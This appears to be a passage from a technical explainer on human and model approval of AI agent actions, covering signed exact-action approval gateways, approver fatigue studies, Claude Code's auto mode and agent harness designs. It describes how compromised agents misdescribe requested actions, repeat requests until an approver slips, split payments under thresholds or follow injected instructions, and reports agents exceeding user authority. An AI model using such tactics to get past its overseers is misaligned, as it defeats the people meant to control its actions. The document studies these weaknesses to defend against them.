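The invoice job could go wrong in the same way. If the customer has already paid by bank transfer and nobody has recorded the payment, a charge of 180 euros to C-417 for invoice 2291 still satisfies every condition in the policy, and the customer pays twice.

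## Approving one exact action: from payment rules to the Agent Step-Up gateway

Asking someone in accounts before charging customer C-417 could prevent a second payment, because that person may remember that the customer has already paid by bank transfer. This works only if that person sees the charge the system is about to make and the system then makes only that charge. European law sets a similar standard for banks when a customer approves an online payment.

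### The payment rule: dynamic linking

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers what it calls strong customer authentication. The bank, or another payment provider, checks at least two kinds of evidence: something the payer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). The check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once. For remote payments, where the European Commission considers the risk of fraud higher, the regulation adds *dynamic linking*:

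- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The provider accepts the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, and a breach of one kind of evidence must not make the others unreliable. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that the provider doesn't have to compute the code on the payer's device.

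A provider may skip the check for a remote payment of up to 30 euros, as long as the payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. It may also skip the check for payees the payer has put on a trusted list, and for the rest of a series of identical payments once the payer has approved the first.

If a payer approves a batch, the code covers the total and the list of payees. Someone pointed out in a question to the EBA that one batch might contain thousands of accounts. Read literally, the batch rule would allow money to move from one listed payee to another, because neither the total nor the list would change. Someone who approves fifty charges by an agent should therefore approve each amount together with its customer.

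A replacement for these rules is close but not yet law. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the new payment regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still had to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) doesn't list the file among the main votes of the late-November session. The 2018 regulation, as amended in 2022 and 2023, therefore still appears to be in force.

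The regulation protects the payer, who in the invoice job is the customer. The manager works for the company receiving the money, so this rule isn't the reason for asking the manager. Many agent actions also have important parts besides an amount and a payee, such as the text of an email or the name of a file to delete. Exact approval applies the idea of dynamic linking to every part of an action.

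### How Agent Step-Up handles the 180-euro charge

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an agent's action only if the agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. As an example of the first condition failing, they cite an earlier two-week test in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset confirmed it, but that person wasn't the agent's owner.

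The Agent Step-Up design puts a gateway on a separate computer between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway holds the credentials for those services, so the agent can't bypass it. For the invoice job, it would work as follows.

1. **Put the call in a standard form.** The agent requests the charge. The gateway rewrites the request so that the same action always produces the same text, and refuses any argument the tool doesn't define. In simplified form, the result is:

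```
tool:      charge_card
class:     pay
customer:  "C-417"
invoice:   2291
amount:    180.00
currency:  "EUR"
session:   "invoice-job-2291"
expires:   18:00
```

2. **Compute the digest.** A standard function, SHA-256, turns this text into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single digit of the amount produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
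3. **Decide whether to ask.** The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the standard form and gives the agent only an identifier.
4. **Draw the card.** The manager's phone opens a page that comes directly from the gateway. Trusted code builds the card on that page from the stored call. Its title names every recipient. The agent's own explanation appears in a folded box marked as untrusted.
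5. **Sign.** The manager approves with a passkey, a secret key on the phone whose signatures anyone can check with a matching public key. The phone signs a value computed from the digest, the approval's identifier and a random number that the gateway uses only once.
6. **Execute the stored call, once.** When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the call it stored in step 3.
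7. **Keep the receipt.** The gateway keeps the signed approval. An auditor with the manager's public key can check it later without access to the gateway.

The table shows what happens if the agent sends the details again in step 6. The digests are invented and shortened.

| What the agent sends with the identifier | Digest | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 5e20… (stored) | The gateway charges 180 euros |
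| The same details | 5e20… | The gateway charges 180 euros |
| 190 euros instead of 180 | b7c4… | Refused; nobody pays anything |
| Customer C-533 instead of C-417 | 09fa… | Refused; nobody pays anything |
| The same details, after the charge | 5e20… | No second charge, because the approval has been used |

To charge 190 euros, the agent would have to submit a new request, and the manager would get a new card. The software takes only a few milliseconds, so nearly all the waiting is for the manager to respond.

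If the payment service's reply gets lost, a retry under the same approval still needs an idempotency key.

### Approving a session, a tool or an exact call

Many agent systems ask for approval of something broader than one call. For the invoice job, the difference would look like this.

| What the manager approves | What the job may do without asking again |
| --- | --- |
| The session | Anything its permissions allow, until the session ends |
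| The charging tool | Charge any customer any amount its permissions allow |
| Similar charges | Charge C-417 up to a set amount, a set number of times, until a set hour |
| The exact call | Charge C-417 180 euros for invoice 2291, once |

Agent Step-Up offers the third option as a tick box. The gateway writes the limits, and the phone signs them along with the digest. The limits may let an amount vary up to a cap, but never a recipient or an account.

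In simulated tests with a fairly attentive approver, approving the session didn't stop any later attempt to change the action, reuse the approval or extend it to a new recipient, while Agent Step-Up stopped them all. Kodathala and colleagues call this result expected, since an approval that doesn't name the action contains nothing to check the action against.

Standing approvals made matters worse when the approver was careless. The success rate for reaching a new recipient rose from 30 to 70 per cent, because a single tap also approved later actions.

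The researchers also examined ten products for building or running agents, most of which have a built-in way to pause for approval. In eight cases, they could measure whether approval was tied to the action. In four of those, something other than the approver could change the action after approval. The OpenAI Agents SDK, the MCP Python SDK and an AutoGen feature for approving code passed, and the eighth case passed only in part.

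Five products recorded the use of an approval only in the run's own saved state, so a harness that restored an older checkpoint after a crash could carry out the same approved action twice. None of the products appears to keep a signed record that an outsider could verify. These findings concern default behavior, and a developer could close several of the gaps, for example by storing each approval outside the run with its own single-use number.

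### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that can prove properties of a security protocol for any number of sessions or find an attack that violates those properties. Their model assumes a completely hostile agent that chooses every request, reads every reply from the gateway and can send the gateway any message.

Tamarin proved that an action runs only if a person approved that action, that each approval leads to at most one execution, and that anyone with the public key can verify what the phone signed. The researchers tested 53 statements, and each result was as expected. Some of the statements were about weaker designs and were expected to be false, so fewer than 53 guarantees were proved.

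The first guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The person decides from the trusted parts of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the phone's owner can register the first passkey.
- The page shows the card that belongs to the value it asks the phone to sign.

The researchers removed the assumptions one at a time, and each time Tamarin found an attack. The single-use guarantee needs none of the three.

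The third assumption is necessary because a passkey signs a value without displaying it. If someone took over the gateway's page, the manager could read one card and sign for another. The receipt would still pass an auditor's check, since it proves only what the phone signed.

### What the trials found

The researchers then ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a compromised agent tried to get unwanted actions past nine kinds of approval. Programs stood in for the human approvers, and one approved 30 per cent of requests without reading them. The results therefore depend partly on how careless the researchers assumed people to be.

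A second test used 609 task-and-attack combinations from AgentDojo, which the Progent tests also used. The agent described the action its user had asked for while requesting a different one. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Only the agent's description | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares what it is shown with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
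| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The 3 per cent in the top row were all actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone. In the bottom row, the first of the three assumptions fails. A good card doesn't help an approver who reads only the agent's explanation, so leaving the explanation out looks safer if people will be reading the cards.

The card also has to be complete. When it showed only the payee and the amount, as a bank's screen might, 20 per cent of attacks got past a fairly attentive approver, even though the agent described its actions truthfully. With the full card, 6 per cent got past. This supports making approval cover more than the payee and amount, which are all that dynamic linking covers.

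Using a second device made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as one on a phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered standing approvals. But none of the experiments tampered with the computer's display, so they couldn't have shown the phone's main advantage. The reasons to use a phone are the possibility that an attacker controls the computer and the signed receipt.

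Repeated requests remain a weakness. When a compromised agent could ask without limit, it always eventually got an approval from the fairly attentive approver. Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session and six calls a minute, and shuts out an agent after three refusals. With these limits, the agent still got an approval in 45 to 60 per cent of trials, because each remaining request is another chance for the approver to make a mistake. These trials can't show how real people respond to many prompts.

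Approval also can't stop an action if the policy doesn't require it. A threshold for single payments doesn't catch a series of payments that are each below it, so the default policy requires a new approval once a user's actions within ten minutes exceed five in number or 200 dollars in total. Attempts to get around the threshold by staying below it all succeeded without this limit, and none succeeded with it.

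The cost in ordinary use was modest. In 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, the agents finished everything with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

### Language models as approvers

Some companies now let a language model answer approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each model saw the user's task with either the agent's description or the trusted card.

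The models refused 30 per cent of the harmful requests with only the description and 98 per cent with the card. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, description | Harmful requests refused, card | Harmless requests refused, card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 40% | 100% | 36% |
| Grok 4.7 | 39% | 100% | 20% |
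| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 19% | 97% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% |
| All 15 models | 30% | 98% | 16% |

The descriptions often contained no sign of the problem, so the low scores in the first column aren't mainly due to poor judgement. In one case, a harmful and a harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart.

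The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw only the description, so the card caused the 16 per cent refusal rate. But the card showed dummy text that the researchers had used in place of real reports and messages, and 88 of the 103 refusals were objections to that text. Without those, the rate would be about 2 per cent. Real cards can cause similar refusals if they show a message in a form its sender wouldn't recognise.

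The agent's explanation did no harm here. Removing it from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The models apparently relied on the trusted details when they had them, unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent.

The researchers wrote all the requests, and there were few of them, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work. Still, the difference between 30 and 98 per cent is large, and every model improved. A company that uses a model to approve actions should at least give it the real call.

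### When the invoice changes after approval

The digest detects changes to the request but not to the facts behind it. Suppose the manager approves the 180-euro charge while the payment service is down, and a colleague then corrects the invoice to 150 euros. When the service comes back, the gateway executes the stored call. The digest matches and the signature is valid, but the customer pays 30 euros too much.

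Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem, because something changes between the check and the action that relies on it. An expiry time on the approval shortens that interval but can't remove it. If the charge is approved against a stated version of the invoice, the approval doesn't cover a changed version.

1. The database gives each invoice a version number that rises with every edit. The harness reads invoice 2291 at version 7 and includes that number in the request, so the card shows it and the digest covers it.
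2. Just before the charge, the database marks the invoice as "being charged", but only if the version is still 7. It does both in one operation.
3. If the version is now 8, the approval is void. The manager gets a new card with the corrected amount.
4. If the version is still 7, the gateway sends the charge. Until the result is known, the database refuses other edits to the invoice.

The mark in step 2 is necessary because the payment company can't check the invoice's version. Without the mark, a colleague could change the invoice between the check and the charge. But the mark also prevents anyone from correcting the invoice while the harness determines what happened after a lost reply.

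Agent Step-Up's standard form has no version field. But its digest covers every argument of a call, so a company could make the version an argument of the charging tool and have the tool check it. Kodathala and colleagues mention another system, AID-Guard, that rechecks the approved request and the state of the outside service when the action takes effect.

The company has to decide which edits raise the version number. If correcting a telephone number raises it, managers will have to approve an unchanged charge again, so probably only changes to the amount, customer or status should raise it. The version number also can't reflect an event that nobody has recorded, such as the bank transfer from C-417.

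### Three other designs

A web page can change between approval and action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval step for agents that use a browser. Just before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the real destination, recipient and amount from the form, not from the button's label. The browser shows these details in its own window, where the page can't alter them, and marks any recipient or amount that the user never mentioned. The default answer is to deny. When the browser sends the form, it compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if they differ.

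Irshad and colleagues tested this on 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks with several language models. Without an approval step, 78 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate was 72 per cent with an ordinary confirmation based on the page's own label, and zero with the Verifiable Action Card. Agents completed 78 per cent of ordinary tasks with the card and 80 per cent without an approval step.

The result of zero depends partly on the simulated user, who refused every action the card marked as risky, while a real user might approve some of them. One attack changed the recipient after approval, and the final comparison stopped it. Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests of changing pages to later work.

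Microsoft's design, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, is closer to Agent Step-Up. Kodathala and colleagues describe it as the strongest outside design they tested. Its digest covers the whole action, each approval works once, and a language model's answer can't count as a person's approval. The design leaves the card and the limits on repeated requests to the application that uses it, and the approver doesn't sign anything.

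The tests also found a small fault in how Microsoft's design writes decimal numbers. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in software written in another programming language. The fault could delay work, but it is safe because the system would refuse a valid approval rather than accept a wrong one. Writing amounts in whole cents, such as 18,000 cents for 180 euros, avoids decimals.

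Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for agents that buy things, so in the invoice job it would suit the customer's side. The buyer sees a particular purchase on a trusted display, then signs a mandate for it. When the agent buys while the buyer is away, the mandate instead sets limits, such as which payees are allowed and how much the agent may spend.

AP2 rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to make a payment outside a signed mandate. Its example display is weaker because it shows a name the merchant chose, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier. Two different payees could therefore look the same to the buyer. A spending limit across several purchases works only if the developer keeps a running total.

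| Design | What the approval covers | What the person sees | Does the approver sign? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European payment rule | Amount and payee | Amount and payee, protected by the provider | Depends on the provider's method |
| Agent Step-Up | Every argument of the call | A card that the gateway builds from the stored call | Yes |
| Verifiable Action Card | Mainly recipient and amount | A card that the browser builds from the real form | No |
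| Microsoft's design | The whole action | Whatever the application shows | No |
| AP2 | The purchase, or limits on purchases | A trusted display; the example shows the merchant's chosen name | Yes |

All of these tie the approval to at least the main details of the action, which simpler ways of asking the user don't do. For example, MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user to fill in a form. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical forms, and both went ahead once the user had accepted. MCP's specification directs sensitive requests to a separate web page instead.

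## What people do with approval prompts: the Claude Code study

An approval card can describe a charge exactly, but it protects the customer only if the manager reads it. Anthropic tested whether people read such requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask the user before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts by default with *auto mode*, in which a separate language model decides whether to allow an action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on human approvers that was part of the case for the change.

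### One dangerous command among the prompts

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode. It published the totals below and the figures 800 and 6, and the other figures are calculated from these.

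| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline fits earlier research on warnings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought if the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app. But the repeated prompts may not have caused the decline, because testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic doesn't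 say whether it timed the dangerous command at random.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and would have lost nothing if a destructive command had run, so developers working on their own projects would probably refuse more often. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures how many people approved one, not how reliable any one person is over a week.

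The experiment also has no matching figure for safe commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but points out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

People can do much better than 13.6 per cent in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60 per cent of those seven. They made only 18 decisions each and read plain descriptions instead of commands. The actions were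 also different, since some people may have wanted the lounge pass.

### Why 97 per cent approval doesn't prove inattention

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users click through permission prompts by reflex.

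The approval rate alone may barely distinguish a perfect reviewer from someone who never looks. If 10 out of 1,000 prompts are for actions the user shouldn't allow, the perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent and the other would approve all of them. The real rate of 97 per cent is lower than either. The comparison with plans doesn't help much, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

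Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

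Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and prompts that didn't explain a command's effect in 31. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do.

Many developers admit that they don't review approval prompts closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Only 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully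 reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, so the true figures may be higher.

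### The sessions Anthropic flagged

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 per cent.

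These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. About six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would then be harmful, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is stronger evidence because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands.

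### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) concludes that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user steps in), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

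That is plausible, but people often interrupt for reasons other than safety. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is that Claude was doing something dangerous. The figures also compare different people, and those who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

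Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and didn't use more safeguards to compensate. Interrupting an agent can also come too late, as it would have at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

### Fewer prompts, and better ones

If people stop paying attention after dozens of approval prompts, a company could reserve the prompts for actions that are hard to undo. Such actions may be rare. Anthropic's February study used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls from its customers' software, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls would trigger about eight prompts.

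Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough, though. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model screened the actions and sent participants only those that needed a human decision. This cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and all seven overreaching actions were among the 10. Participants still blocked only 54 per cent of the overreaching actions, no better than the 60 per cent among people who decided on every action. Eighteen prompts may have been too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a full working day.

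A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on every action. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt that they had dealt with the risk.

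There is stronger support for improving the prompts. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The approval card shows the correct file name and recipient, but it doesn't show that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private. Exact approval would not prevent this unless the card also showed where the file's contents came from.

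The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
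| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only rearranged it, may have had no effect, because the plausible range for the adjusted difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also expect trouble when half of all requests are unsafe, and real requests almost never are. The better prompt takes twice as long as the short one, or 55 minutes instead of 27 for 100 prompts, so a company that wants good prompts also needs to ask for fewer approvals.

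### Approving the plan

Another option is to ask people about the plan and leave the individual commands to the agent. This matches how users and agents already divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made roughly 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also intervened more often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent) than because it was about to run a risky command (34 per cent).

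Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end.

None of this measures how many harmful actions a plan review prevents. A plan also covers only the actions expected when it is written. A sensible plan for the staging task at PocketOS would not have included deleting a volume. To catch that deletion, the harness would have had to detect that the agent had departed from the plan and prompt for approval again, which brings back a check on individual actions.

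### Letting a model review each action

Auto mode is such a check. It lets routine actions through and sends the rest to a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that auto mode mistakenly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Auto mode also allowed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate of misses could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it might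 treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode did worse in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 19 of 52 that were within it.

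Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. A request to delete old files might not mention that the agent should delete only the user's own. The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product's check judge the same actions again. (The first figures differ from those above because the checks don't always give the same answer.)

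| Product | Unauthorised actions approved, original request | With the rules stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the rules stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20 to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. This is a best case, because the researchers took the added rules from the answer key. Many of the original requests were also deliberately vague, so the error rates don't describe ordinary work. Still, writing down a job's limits looks like an easy improvement, whoever reviews the agent's actions.

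The two sets of results are consistent. Auto mode does well when a command is dangerous in almost any setting, as in the experiment with 1,053 testers, but much worse when the same command would be fine for one target and wrong for another. The owner of the files may immediately know whether the target is right, if they read the prompt.

Anthropic's experiment is good evidence for using auto mode instead of approving prompts out of habit, but it doesn't show that a model should replace a careful reviewer who knows the system. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

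### Adding a second person

For the most serious actions, a company could require a second person's approval. Half the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues already required additional human review for high-risk changes. None of the studies here tests how well a second person catches an agent's dangerous actions, but Anthropic's figures suggest that a tired second reviewer would add little. If two people each independently caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25 per cent. Testers also refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

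Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to the work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' code changes by 400 people on GitHub. Approvals rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with all code.

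Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also wrote fewer comments. But the agents improved during that period, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

A second approver is most useful when they know something the first doesn't. For example, someone in accounts might know about C-417's bank transfer. But if the company sent every charge above 100 euros to both the manager and accounts, both might soon be approving dozens a day. A higher threshold for the second approval would keep those requests rare enough for someone to check the bank records each time.

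## Putting the parts in one system: Agent libOS and Praxa

The invoice job needs permissions, a lease, an approval and an idempotency key, and these can conflict. For example, an approval that works only once can stop the harness from safely retrying a charge whose reply was lost. Two research systems from 2026, Agent libOS and Praxa, combine many of these parts.

### Agent libOS: recording the charge before sending it

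*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026; first version June) describes a layer of software between an agent and everything the agent can affect. It is meant for agents that can pick up new skills and write their own tools as they run, and it is designed to keep their permissions from growing along with their tools.

Each agent runs as a process that holds capabilities, which are permissions tied to particular resources. A capability can expire or run out after a set number of uses. The invoice job might hold one for a single charge to customer C-417. The company can also set a ceiling for the whole task. An action has to fit both the capability and the ceiling, stay within budget, and either satisfy a fixed policy or get a person's approval. A manager's approval therefore can't make up for a missing capability. Separate checks control which recipients can get sensitive data.

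A charge then goes through four steps.

1. **Prepare.** In one database transaction, Agent libOS checks the permissions, reserves one use of the capability and records the intended charge.
2. **Dispatch.** It checks again for anything that has changed, then sends the request.
3. **Classify.** It records the charge as committed, failed or unknown.
4. **Settle.** If it can establish that the charge never started, it restores the reserved use. Otherwise the use is spent, even if the outcome is unknown.

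After a crash and restart, Agent libOS never resends a charge that may already have gone out. It never treats a timeout or a dead process as proof that the charge didn't go out. If a developer has connected a way to look up receipts, Agent libOS checks for one. Without a receipt, the charge's status stays unknown and the job shows as "needs attention".

Zhang tested this on 33 scripted tasks, some of which tried to gain permissions through new skills, tools or child processes. All 33 tasks succeeded, none of the 119 effects was unauthorised, and Agent libOS refused nothing it should have allowed. With a plain wrapper around the same tools, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised, but Zhang built that wrapper without the checks. Removing the approval check from Agent libOS caused no unauthorised effects either, so these tasks don't show how much that check adds.

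Agent libOS also passed all six crash tests, each of which had a worker crash at a different point around an outside call. In another test, it sorted out 1,000 unresolved effects among 100,000 old ones at startup. Twelve runs with a real model all finished safely and correctly. In three of them, the agent had to make a partial refund with an idempotency key after a restart, while ignoring a planted instruction. With only twelve runs, the true failure rate could be above 20 per cent.

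Zhang doesn't claim that Agent libOS prevents prompt injection, isolates programs as strictly as an operating system's kernel does, undoes irreversible effects or guarantees that each effect happens exactly once. An administrator with access to the database could alter its records.

### Praxa: proposed, admitted, dispatched, verified

When an agent reports that it has "charged the customer", the model may only have requested the charge, or the harness may only have sent it. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, July 2026) presents Praxa, a harness that keeps these stages separate.

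In Praxa, the model can only propose a charge. Ordinary code admits or denies it, taking the sender's identity and permissions from the server's own records instead of from the request. A separate broker, which holds the credentials, dispatches the charge. Praxa then reads the result back from the payment service and marks the charge as verified, failed or uncertain. It doesn't mark a charge as verified just because the service replied that it had accepted the request, whereas Agent libOS can record a charge as committed based on the service's reply.

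Reading back the requested change can still miss other changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved update that marks an invoice as paid but also triggers a database rule, which adds a notification nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, holds the database transaction open, compares all the changes with the approved ones and commits only if they match. On 12 business tasks, it rejected all 117 runs in which planted faults had led to a wrong result and accepted all 36 correct runs. A workflow that rolled back only when a tool reported an error accepted all 117 wrong results. EffectMatch can't hold back a card payment this way, so it can only check the payment afterwards.

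There is less evidence for Praxa than for Agent libOS. Creadore reports that Praxa passed 1,027 unit tests and 89 tests in the type of server environment it uses. These show that the code follows its own rules, but the raw logs aren't available. In a pilot with GPT-4.1 mini, an agent attempted 12 tasks three times each, with and without an added layer for planning, checking and rollback. The agent passed 17 of 36 attempts either way, but with the added layer it used 37 per cent more input tokens and 51 per cent more output tokens. The layer may not have helped because the same model did the work and checked it, so it could repeat its own mistakes.

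A later test compared two ways of coordinating agents and simulated a crash just after a change had committed. Both recovered in all 18 cases.

None of this tests whether Praxa stops unauthorised actions under attack. Creadore had planned 420 scenarios to test this, including forged permissions, swapped approvals and duplicate deliveries, but had not run any of them. Creadore therefore does not claim that Praxa is secure against attackers, safe in production or useful to its users.

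### When an approval expires in the queue

Suppose the manager approves the 180-euro charge at 16:00 and the approval expires at 18:00. The payment service is busy, and the job doesn't get a worker until 18:05. The harness should ask again, but if this happens often, the manager will stop reading the cards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns about this fatigue and about the opposite mistake of asking too rarely and acting on outdated permission.

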